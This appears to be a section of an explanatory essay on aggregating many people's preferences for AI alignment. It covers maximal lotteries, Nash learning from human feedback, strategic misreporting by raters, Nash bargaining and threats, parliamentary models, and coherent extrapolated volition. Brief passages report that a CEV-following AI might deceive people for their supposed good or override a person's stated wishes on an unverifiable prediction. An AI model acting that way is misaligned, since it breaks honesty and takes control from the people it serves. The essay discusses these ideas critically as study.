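One method does achieve the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee. It comes from an older idea called the *maximal lottery*, in which the group chooses a set of probabilities over the options instead of a single winner. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

the average of M(y, z) is at least 0, where y is drawn from p and z from q.

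No other lottery would beat it in a majority contest on average. Such a lottery always exists, because finding one is the same as finding the best strategy in a two-player game where both players have the same moves and one's gain is the other's loss.

In the Condorcet cycle at the start, the maximal lottery gives P, Q and R a one-third chance each. Compared with choosing P for certain, it offers a one-third chance of Q, which loses to P by one vote, and a one-third chance of R, which beats P by one vote. These margins cancel out, so the lottery ties with P, and it ties with Q and R for the same reason. When one option wins all its majority contests, the maximal lottery always picks it. The five people whose reward model chose Q would therefore get P.

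*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train the model against other versions of itself, rather than reducing people's choices to one score for each answer. They aim for a model whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other model.

Gölz and colleagues' proof shows why Nash learning loses less welfare than Borda count. People prefer the best possible policy's answers to Nash learning's at most half the time, which limits how much better that policy can be for them on average. Borda count compares its winner and the best policy only with the other options, not with each other, so its guarantee loses the same factor twice, which is why the factor is squared. The penalty for drifting doesn't weaken Nash learning's guarantee, as long as the comparison is with policies that have drifted no further.

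Nash learning still follows the majority wherever there is a clear one. If four-fifths of the customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an assistant trained this way will leave it out, because its guarantee covers only the average over everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested what happens to particular groups, using data from 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and looked at six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random did better, at 1.12, and Brodkey and colleagues' own method, which can serve different groups differently, did best, at 1.08.

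A lottery also suits repeated decisions better than single, irreversible ones. An assistant that answers the same question for a million people can give each of three answers to about a third of them. But if an AI makes one irreversible decision by lottery, most of a divided population will get something they voted against, even if the draw is fair.

### Voting dishonestly

Voters can get their way by lying, just as Ana could by exaggerating when the AI added up utilities. In the Borda election that Q won by 7 points to 6, suppose two of P's three supporters falsely rank Q last. Q drops to 5 points, R rises to 4, and P wins with 6. Both still rank P above Q and have only moved R, yet the winner changes from Q to P, which violates Arrow's second condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have a reason to misreport their preferences in RLHF.

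A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for such rules in a setting where an AI repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. In one family of rules, people vote separately on each choice, and only the side they pick counts. Exaggerating how much they care then achieves nothing, and voting for the option they like less can only hurt them.

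The simplest member of this family is *random dictatorship*, in which the AI makes each choice as a randomly selected person would. A lie affects the result only when the liar is selected, and then it gives her something she likes less. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that also respects unanimity. Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumption about utilities allows other such rules. They also show that developers don't have to draw lots, because they can train one model that gives each person the same utility as drawing lots would on average, or comes as close as they like.

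Honesty has a price. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's utilities from real choices in four settings, and calculated how much total welfare a random dictatorship would lose compared with simply maximising the total:

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Two answers from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 |
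| Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In decisions about kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features should count in someone's favour but differed over how much. In trolley problems, where a vehicle will kill one group or the other, they also often disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against someone. The food figures come from only 19 people involved with one charity, while 2,387 people compared the model answers.

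In theory the loss has no limit. If a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else is mildly against it, a random dictator will usually come from the majority. None of the four data sets showed this pattern. But even among the people comparing model answers, some would have been better off with an AI that chose at random, whether the developers used RLHF, random dictatorship or the sum of utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of welfare for each person, though this lowers average welfare.

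Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that RLHF becomes strategyproof when raters never make mistakes and the choices in training match those the AI will face later. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about manipulation because the two results assume different uses of the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the AI picks each option with the probability the fitted model predicts, so an option with 60% support has roughly a 60% chance of being picked. In the Borda example, developers train the AI to give the highest-scoring answer, and a few dishonest votes can change which answer that is. Current training pushes towards high scores, so the warning is probably closer to practice. Hired raters may have little reason to vote dishonestly, but an organised group would have more if it knew that its votes would shape an assistant used by a billion people.

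### Who votes, and on what

All these rules need a list of voters and a list of options, which voting theory doesn't provide. The makers of the household robot would have to decide whether the toddler gets a vote, and whether the grandparent with Alzheimer's disease votes in person or through someone else. Miller also wanted alignment researchers to consider animals, which can't express preferences by comparing two paragraphs of text.

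Companies already make these decisions when they recruit raters. In the case where Wojtowicz and colleagues found RLHF to be a random dictatorship, each person's chance of being the dictator equals their share of the ratings. Someone who rates 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who rates 100, and someone who rates none has no influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should set these weights is a governance question, and they leave it open.

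The options also come from the company. Raters choose between answers that its model happened to write, to prompts that it happened to include, and if both answers are bad they can only pick the less bad one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should have a say much earlier. They go through the development of an AI system and list the decisions that a group could make together, starting with whether to build the system at all. Others include which data to collect, who labels it and how, what the system should optimise, and how to trade accuracy against safety or cost. (Some companies have also asked the public to help write the principles that guide a model's behaviour.)

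Bachmann and colleagues want everyone affected by an AI system to count as a stakeholder, which for a popular assistant could include most of the public. They accept that some people may deserve more weight than others on a particular decision. They would let a deliberative council, advised by experts, decide how much, though someone would still have to choose the council.

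## Bargaining between people's values

A majority can vote for something that leaves the minority worse off than if nobody had voted. Bargaining is supposed to prevent this, because anyone who would lose from a deal can refuse it. On this view, an AI that serves many people should aim for a deal that all of them prefer to having no deal. Several deals may meet that condition, so the AI also needs a rule for choosing between them.

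### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but want different terms, such as an employer and a labour union. What each of them gets if the talks fail is the *disagreement point*. Nash measured every deal from there, and concluded that they should choose the one with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

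where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they don't agree. For a larger group, we multiply everybody's gains together.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each get 0 if they can't agree. Any option that gives one of them nothing then has a product of 0, however much the others like it. The products are 10 × 10 × 0 = 0 for P, 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 for Q and 0 × 0 × 30 = 0 for R, so Q wins.

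This calculation doesn't compare Chloe's gains with Ana's. When we added utilities, dividing Chloe's by three changed the winner from R to P. Here it divides every product by three, so Q still wins with 96. Moving the zero point of her scale makes no difference either, because her utility from the deal and her utility without one move by the same amount.

Nash also allowed people to agree on a lottery between options. A two-thirds chance of P and a one-third chance of R would give Ana and Ben an expected utility of 6.7 each and Chloe 10. The product is about 444, which is higher than Q's, so Q is the solution only if the AI has to choose a single option.

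Nash derived the product from four conditions:

- People don't settle for a deal if another one is better for all of them.
- Changing the scale of someone's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- If the situation is the same for both people, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can take the deal with the highest product and choose units that make each person's gain 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the first would have a product above 1. We can then add deals until the set is symmetrical between the two people, keeping every total at or below 2. In this larger set they must gain equally, and the best equal deal gives them 1 each. That deal was available from the start,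 so by the fourth condition they should still choose it when we remove the added deals.

Ignoring people's scales can leave the needier person with less. Suppose a poor woman and a rich man must agree on how to divide £90, or get nothing. His utility is the number of pounds he receives, but hers is the square root of that number, because the first few pounds matter most to her. The product of their utilities is highest when she gets £30 and he gets £60. She gets less because she is more afraid of leaving with nothing, though many people would think her need was a reason to give her more. The blog post *Gains from trade* objects that multiplying utilities "makes no intrinsic sense". Nash meant the third condition to express equal bargaining skill, and his rule is easier to defend as a forecast of what two skilled bargainers would accept than as an account of fairness.

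### Trading when people care about different things

In Nash's own example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The swap alone makes both better off because they value the same objects differently.

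Groups with different values could trade in a similar way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a scenario in which most people want something like an ideal version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes groups wouldn't need to divide anything. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create a society that was both very blissful and very wise.

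Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares compromising over values with fighting over them. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each side has a 50% chance of building the first AGI and imposing its values. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists would miss least, and Tomasik guesses that each side might then get a guaranteed 60.

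Similar values don't guarantee a good trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Some people would also rather gamble than share. If someone thinks doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable, a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe is worth twice as much to them as a guaranteed half.

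### A parliament of delegates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a form of bargaining for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who gives egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism 10% would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of her income to reducing the risk of human extinction. The utilitarian delegates would secure the donation by giving up their influence on matters they cared about less.

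Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists could ignore them. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament will pick an option at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates how this belief encourages compromise. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 strongly object to the pie, and ten of them also strongly object to the clams. Few delegates rank curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so they will probably settle on it to avoid any chance of a dish they hate.

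If the parliament makes decisions one at a time, its choices can cycle, as majority votes can. A single vote on everything would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think it would be far too complex to give much practical guidance.

In 2016, Arbital's page on CEV adapted the parliamentary model to represent people instead of moral theories, as Cederborg recounts in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The page uses the model to reassure animal-rights activists that they needn't seize control of the AI. The reasoning is that few people would badly want to hurt animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted, so a small group that strongly objected could spend its influence on protecting them. Dale and Saad also support a parliamentary approach to alignment.

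Replacing theories with people changes the model in two ways. Kira can refuse to give delegates to a theory she finds monstrous, but an AI that represents everybody has to give delegates to monstrous people too, unless someone decides whom to leave out. People, unlike theories, can also suffer when other delegates vote against them.

### When 1% want everyone else to suffer

Because the delegates believe the draw will decide the outcome, their disagreement point (what happens if bargaining fails) is a random dictatorship. This lottery treats everyone equally, but it gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, which is the flaw Cederborg found in the parliamentary version of CEV.

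In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the argument and put rough numbers on it. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Let a good future be worth 1 to an ordinary person and having nothing be worth 0. If the other 99% would all choose the good future, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

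An ordinary person would rather have nothing than face this lottery, so their delegate would give up the entire future in exchange for a promise not to create the hell.

If the hell were 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and the delegate would accept a future far worse than nothing. A much smaller cruel group, even one person in a million, would have the same power if the AI could devise a hell about a million times as bad. The delegates bargain as though 1% of the votes could produce the hell, even though the parliament would never actually draw lots.

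These figures show the most that ordinary people would concede. How much the cruel group gets also depends on what would satisfy it. Cederborg imagines religious fanatics who want the AI to punish heretics as severely as possible, but would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. A deal with them has to include some punishment, because more land or money wouldn't satisfy them.

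Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build an AI that pursues CEV.

A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* doubts that the problem would matter in practice, because they think true fanatics are rare and would change their minds on reflection. Minds designed to have good lives might also be able to feel happiness about as intensely as suffering, unlike minds shaped by evolution. Cederborg replies that the rule favours whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever group the AI serves. That is true, but the size of the advantage depends on the group. If 1% wanted to do something only ten times as bad as a good future is good, the lottery would still be worth 0.89 times as much as a good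 future to everyone else.

Cederborg's proposed fix would give people a say over preferences about them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve, for example, unless the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of the AI considering it. This would stop the fanatics from bargaining with his suffering, but it would require a definition of which preferences are about him. If Steve is a burglar, his victims' wish to see him in prison seems to be about him, and he probably wouldn't approve of the AI considering it.

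### Choosing another disagreement point

In an imaginary parliament, someone has to choose what happens if there is no deal, whereas in a real negotiation this is a matter of fact, though people may disagree about it. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, much depends on this choice because nobody will accept less than they would get without a deal, and someone with little to gain from a deal is in a stronger position to demand better terms.

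Here is what Nash's rule gives Ana, Ben and Chloe from four different starting points, if they can agree on any lottery between P and R:

| Utilities without a deal (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Chance of P | Ana and Ben each expect | Chloe expects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0, 0 | 67% | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 72% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 8, 5, 5 | 82% | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| −30, −30, 0 | 0% | 0 | 30.0 |

A natural choice for the disagreement point is the status quo, which is how Roth (1977) describes it in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. This choice favours people who are already doing well. If Ana's starting utility is 8 instead of 5, Chloe gains about a third less from the deal, although her own starting utility hasn't changed. Ben benefits from Ana's higher starting utility because he wants the same thing she does.

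A world without the AI may differ from the status quo, which might not last. Using that world as the starting point for bargaining favours people who can manage without the AI. A healthy billionaire can hold out for good terms, while a dying woman whom only a superintelligence could cure would accept almost anything. It also gives a veto to people who would rather have no AI than one that fails to punish the wicked. Cederborg has pointed out that two people are enough to rule out every deal, if one insists on punishing the other and the other would rather have no AI than be punished.

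The starting point for bargaining could also be what people would have if everyone left them alone. Nash's original model is close to this, because neither person can affect the other without consent. Fanatics could then not hurt anyone without a deal, so nobody would have to make concessions to stop them. But this starting point favours people who can look after themselves, and the toddler and the grandparent in the robot's household would do very badly. Someone would also have to decide what belongs to whom, which is especially unclear for distant galaxies.

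Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the possibility of giving each person the utility of their worst available option. With only P, Q and R, this produces the zeros in the first row. The last row shows the result of adding S, the option that gave Ana and Ben −30 each and Chloe 0. Nobody would choose S, but avoiding it is such a large gain for Ana and Ben that the rule selects R, the worst of the original options for them. One remedy is to count only Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude S.

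### Threats

People can also change the disagreement point deliberately. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have 5 without a deal, but Chloe commits to a threat: if the talks fail, she will wreck something that Ana and Ben depend on. That would reduce their utilities to 0 and hers to 4. Nash's rule now gives P only a 58% chance. Without having to carry out the threat, Chloe raises her expected utility from 8.3 to 12.7, while Ana's and Ben's each fall from 7.2 to 5.8.

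In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to situations where threats matter. Accounting for threats makes sense for predicting how people will bargain, but an AI that aimed for the resulting agreement would reward extortion.

Threats could become a serious problem if groups with different values bargain over vast resources in the future. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and so may lose resources to those who do. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

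Bostrom wanted to forbid the delegates from blackmailing one another but, according to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, had not fully specified what counted as blackmail. This is hard to do because refusing to cooperate can hurt people as much as attacking them does. Most people consider it fair bargaining when a union threatens to strike, but would call it extortion if a doctor threatened to abandon a patient halfway through an operation, even though both are threats to withhold work. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what each person was entitled to expect, which is the same question as where to put the disagreement point.

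A ban on blackmail wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics anyway. They really do want something terrible and aren't just pretending to in order to get a better deal, so their delegates would be representing them honestly.

### Bargaining and power

Even without threats, a deal can preserve existing inequalities of power. Tomasik sets each side's disagreement point at its chance of winning a fight. With a simple formula for the possible compromises between the ecologists and the animal welfarists, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63 when each side has a 50% chance. If the ecologists' chance rises to 80%, the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89, though neither side's values have changed. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness but sees no way to avoid it.

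An AI's designers could give everyone an equal starting point regardless of their real power, but powerful people might then not agree. Another commenter on Cederborg's post argues that governments with large armies will accept a proposal only if it beats what they could get without a deal. A deal that gives them at least that much will preserve much of their advantage, but if the designers offer less, those governments may prevent the AI from being built or build their own.

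The timing of the deal matters too. Forethought points out that some people could now get nearly everything they want from a small share of the future's resources. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about getting more of everything and be much harder to satisfy. The distribution of power may also have changed by then.

Bargaining can still protect a weak group better than adding up utilities does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version of Nash's rule, which raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each group's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Maximising the weighted sum gives the larger group its favourite and the smaller group nothing. The weighted Nash rule instead produces a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the larger group's favourite and a one-third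 chance of the compromise, so the expected utilities are 0.9 for the larger group and about 0.23 for the smaller.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless tentatively prefer one form of weighted sum for dealing with moral uncertainty. The case for bargaining is stronger when the parties are people, because people, unlike moral theories, can leave the negotiations and build a rival AI.

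## Acting on what people would agree to want

Bargaining starts from what people already want. If fanatics want heretics to suffer, an AI that arranges deals has to negotiate over that wish, even if it rests on a mistake. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI first works out what the fanatics, the heretics and everyone else would want if they knew more, had heard more arguments and understood themselves better. It then acts only where those wants agree.

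In the 2004 paper that introduced the idea, Yudkowsky also wanted to know what people would choose if they "had grown up farther together". He didn't want the AI to model who each of us would become alone in a padded cell, because living with others helps make people kinder.

### How extrapolation changes a wish

Sometimes a person asks for the wrong thing only because they lack a fact. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B.

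The case is harder when Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Here the AI discounts Fred's hatred because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, not because he has a fact about Steve wrong.

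Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, the AI might be able to predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. The distance is short for box B, which Fred would accept at once, and medium for giving up the murder. A wish at a long distance would baffle him.

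Yudkowsky thinks friends should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, since people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, which means overriding Fred based on a prediction that Fred can't check.

### What counts as agreement

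The AI wouldn't have to predict every individual correctly. It might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without knowing how any one of them would decide. Yudkowsky worried about modeling people in much more detail, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person.

Wishes *cohere* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. This isn't a majority vote. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple one shows how it could happen. Out of 100 people, 60 who each count for 0.1 add up to 6, and 10 who each count for 1 add up to 10. Somebody still has to justify the 0.1 and the 1, and that is an interpersonal comparison, so extrapolation doesn't remove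 the hardest part of adding up utilities. (Arbital's page suggested a parliament of delegates instead, which turned out to favour people who want to hurt others.)

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He wouldn't have the AI fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would have it stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

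Under these rules, fanatics couldn't extort much by wanting a hell for heretics, since the AI wouldn't create one without broad agreement and nobody would need to make concessions to prevent it. But they might still be able to block medical treatment for heretics, if strong opposition from a few can cancel a mild preference of the many.

Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky had a related worry that rules requiring so much agreement could trap humanity in whatever the programmers first wrote. He thought a strong enough winning side might have to be able to rewrite the whole process, which weakens the protection for minorities. He accepted that 80% of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he still refused to include a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten.

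*Position* (2026) takes the opposite view. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of a well-meant deception. The paper proposes requirements, such as honesty, that no extrapolated wish could override.

### Agreeing on a method before knowing the answer

Arbital's page uses an analogy to explain how people who disagree about outcomes could agree on CEV. One physicist thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another thinks it has a millionth of that. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with a compromise that both consider wrong, but they might agree to let an AI work out the mass from the evidence.

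Suppose Ana and Ben expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. Ana would like the AI to follow hers, but she needs Chloe's support, and Chloe has no reason to give it unless she thinks Ana's volition is closer to her own than Ben's is. Anyone recruiting allies has the same problem. Extrapolating everybody's volition is then a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. They could agree on it years before anyone can build the AI, and set up checks on whoever eventually does.

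Acting on what people would agree to want also gives them less reason to fight over who controls the AI. Habryka (2026) guesses in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that almost any human's extrapolated values would produce a good future, but still wants broad representation, partly to avoid arms races.

The comparison with physics makes the proposal look better than it is. Both physicists believe that there is a correct mass, and each expects the evidence to prove them right. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers agree to include the whole world in the extrapolation for much the same reason: they expect everyone to accept Islam after enough reflection. Alice and Bob likewise both liked their bet on the colour of the cake because each expected to win. Such an agreement may break down once the result can be reliably forecast, and Arbital's page acknowledges that people will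 agree more easily if the AI hasn't produced an answer or doesn't reveal it.

A commenter on the same page doubts that counting everyone alive equally is the obvious choice. A rich woman could propose weights based on current influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children could ask for a share for future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter would expect a design that gives each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to defect.

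The commenter grants that a vastly richer world could satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources however rich the world gets. The objection seems right about people who already have power, since they would give up the most. Equal weights do more to reassure people who expect to be shut out.

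### Where people still disagree

According to Arbital's page, the AI should stop a badly aimed superintelligence from turning people into paperclips, because almost everyone would want it to, but it should not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would probably go on disagreeing about them.

That works for pizza because each person can order their own. It works less well for the household robot when the teenager wants music and the grandparent wants quiet, because if the robot does nothing, the music stays on. Similarly, if an AI stays out of a dispute over distant galaxies, whoever reaches them first gets them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open until humanity decides, but this helps only with decisions that can wait.

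Arbital's page gives an example that goes beyond leaving things alone. Two people ask for juice, and you can bring only one kind. You should bring one that they both like and that isn't poisoned. If there is no such juice, you should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide who gets their preference. The coin flip is sensible, but it is already an aggregation rule, because the two people don't agree on who should win.

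An AI can also help a single person whose preferences are inconsistent. For example, someone may prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer all three at once and see which they take, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza is safe. It shouldn't give pepperoni to a vegetarian on the grounds that pepperoni would taste best.

Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that if nothing coheres, humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and the AI should shut down rather than force a result. According to Arbital's page, a total failure more likely means that the programmers chose a silly definition of what people want and should think again. They can't revise the definition many times, because the one that passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

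*Aligned to whom?* offers another fallback, in which the AI looks for shared principles about how to handle deep moral disagreement. People who can't agree on zoos might agree to vote on them. If they can't agree on a procedure either, someone has to choose one for them, again from voting, bargaining and adding up.

How much of a problem limited agreement is depends on how much the AI is supposed to do. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it. Limited agreement could be enough for that, since few people want humanity to die out, but it isn't enough for running a civilisation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint and plans for many groups pursuing different goals.

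### Whether the order of reflection matters

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An AI working out what she would want on reflection must decide whether its model of her should read the novel. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. If the model reads it early, it will judge every later argument as an egoist would.

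More intelligence doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith also pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. Humans have no goal written down in their heads that the AI could use to check whether the smarter version still wants the same thing, so the way the AI extrapolates people partly creates the values it is supposed to discover.

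Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. The AI can't begin by asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because it would already need the definition. It has to start with a simpler change, such as imagining that you knew more facts, then ask that better-informed version of you what wisdom is, and use the answer in the next round. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different final answers, and didn't much mind as long as humanity ended up somewhere good.

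The AI also has to choose whether to extrapolate each person's values separately or combine everyone's values first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have views on two principles but haven't yet thought about zoos. Anyone who accepts both principles will, on reflection, want to ban zoos.

| | Captivity wrongs an animal | The law should stop people wronging animals | Would ban zoos on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
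| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |

If the AI extrapolates each person's views and then takes a majority vote, zoos stay open by two to one. If it first takes a vote on the principles, both pass by two to one, and reflection on the combined view leads to a ban, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned a new fact.

Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, favors combining people's values before extrapolating them, arguing that people's ideals for the whole universe differ far more than their everyday conduct. A defender of CEV replied in the comments that the AI should mostly model how people would choose in concrete situations they were living through, which leaves less room for ideology. When asked whether that had always been the plan, the defender admitted that they hadn't explicitly formulated the issue at the time.

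### Whose wishes count

The default is to include every living human, even young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. A baby has no wish to grow into an adult, so Yudkowsky feared that an AI following only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a very capable infant. He had similar doubts about people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue.

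This was one reason he didn't give each person a separate extrapolation to live by. He also pointed out that a collective process can allow individuals to go their own way, whereas separate processes could never jointly rewrite the rules that divide them.

Animals get no share of their own. Arbital's page argues that if animals deserve one, people's extrapolated volitions will grant it anyway, and that animals' own extrapolated wishes might be appalling. The page admits that the same reasoning would let the people who built the AI extrapolate only themselves. It therefore relies on a political argument, that animals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out.

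Toddlers and uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either. The editors include them because ignoring living people would be unkind, because their relatives might object, and because they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes. The last reason also applies to animals, and to digital minds if anyone builds them. Including only living people therefore isn't a principled account of who matters, though the rule is easy to remember and suits everyone now able to fight over it.

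Beings outside the boundary would depend on human goodwill, with influence through the people who care about them or would care if they knew more. The living could likewise vote to add the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard. If digital minds had equal votes from the start, anyone able to copy them could manufacture a majority. A commenter on Armstrong's post sketched an alternative covering every kind of being, but had to add rules to stop groups from taking over by multiplying.

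### Checking the result

Before launching something irreversible, the programmers might want to see what it would do. Yudkowsky thought even a good future would horrify whoever looked. Abolitionists from 1800 who saw America in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but recoil from interracial marriage. Arbital's page describes ancient Greeks who peek at their AI's plans and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss an error that leads the AI to turn them into paperclips.

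Yudkowsky describes a possible compromise in which a volunteer, the "last judge", would see the outcome and send back a single bit, stop or go. This would let the programmers reject a future without being able to change its details. In the version on Arbital's page, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is stop, so that no other information gets out.

However, someone who rejects enough designs is in effect editing the outcome. Picking among three designs gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and picking among sixteen gives them 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts.

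Arbital's page also has a longer procedure in case most people turn out to be selfish. Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily make it legal to create artificial people and hurt them:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors votes yes or no on the result.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard others if it had unchecked power.
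3. The contributors vote on the new result, and a second no shuts the AI down.

The contributors can't amend anything, and the AI ignores any wish they have to hold out for a better version. But only they have a veto, and those who contributed more have more weight in it. A government that distrusted them would have a reason to buy a place among them or build its own AI, and CEV was meant to prevent that contest.

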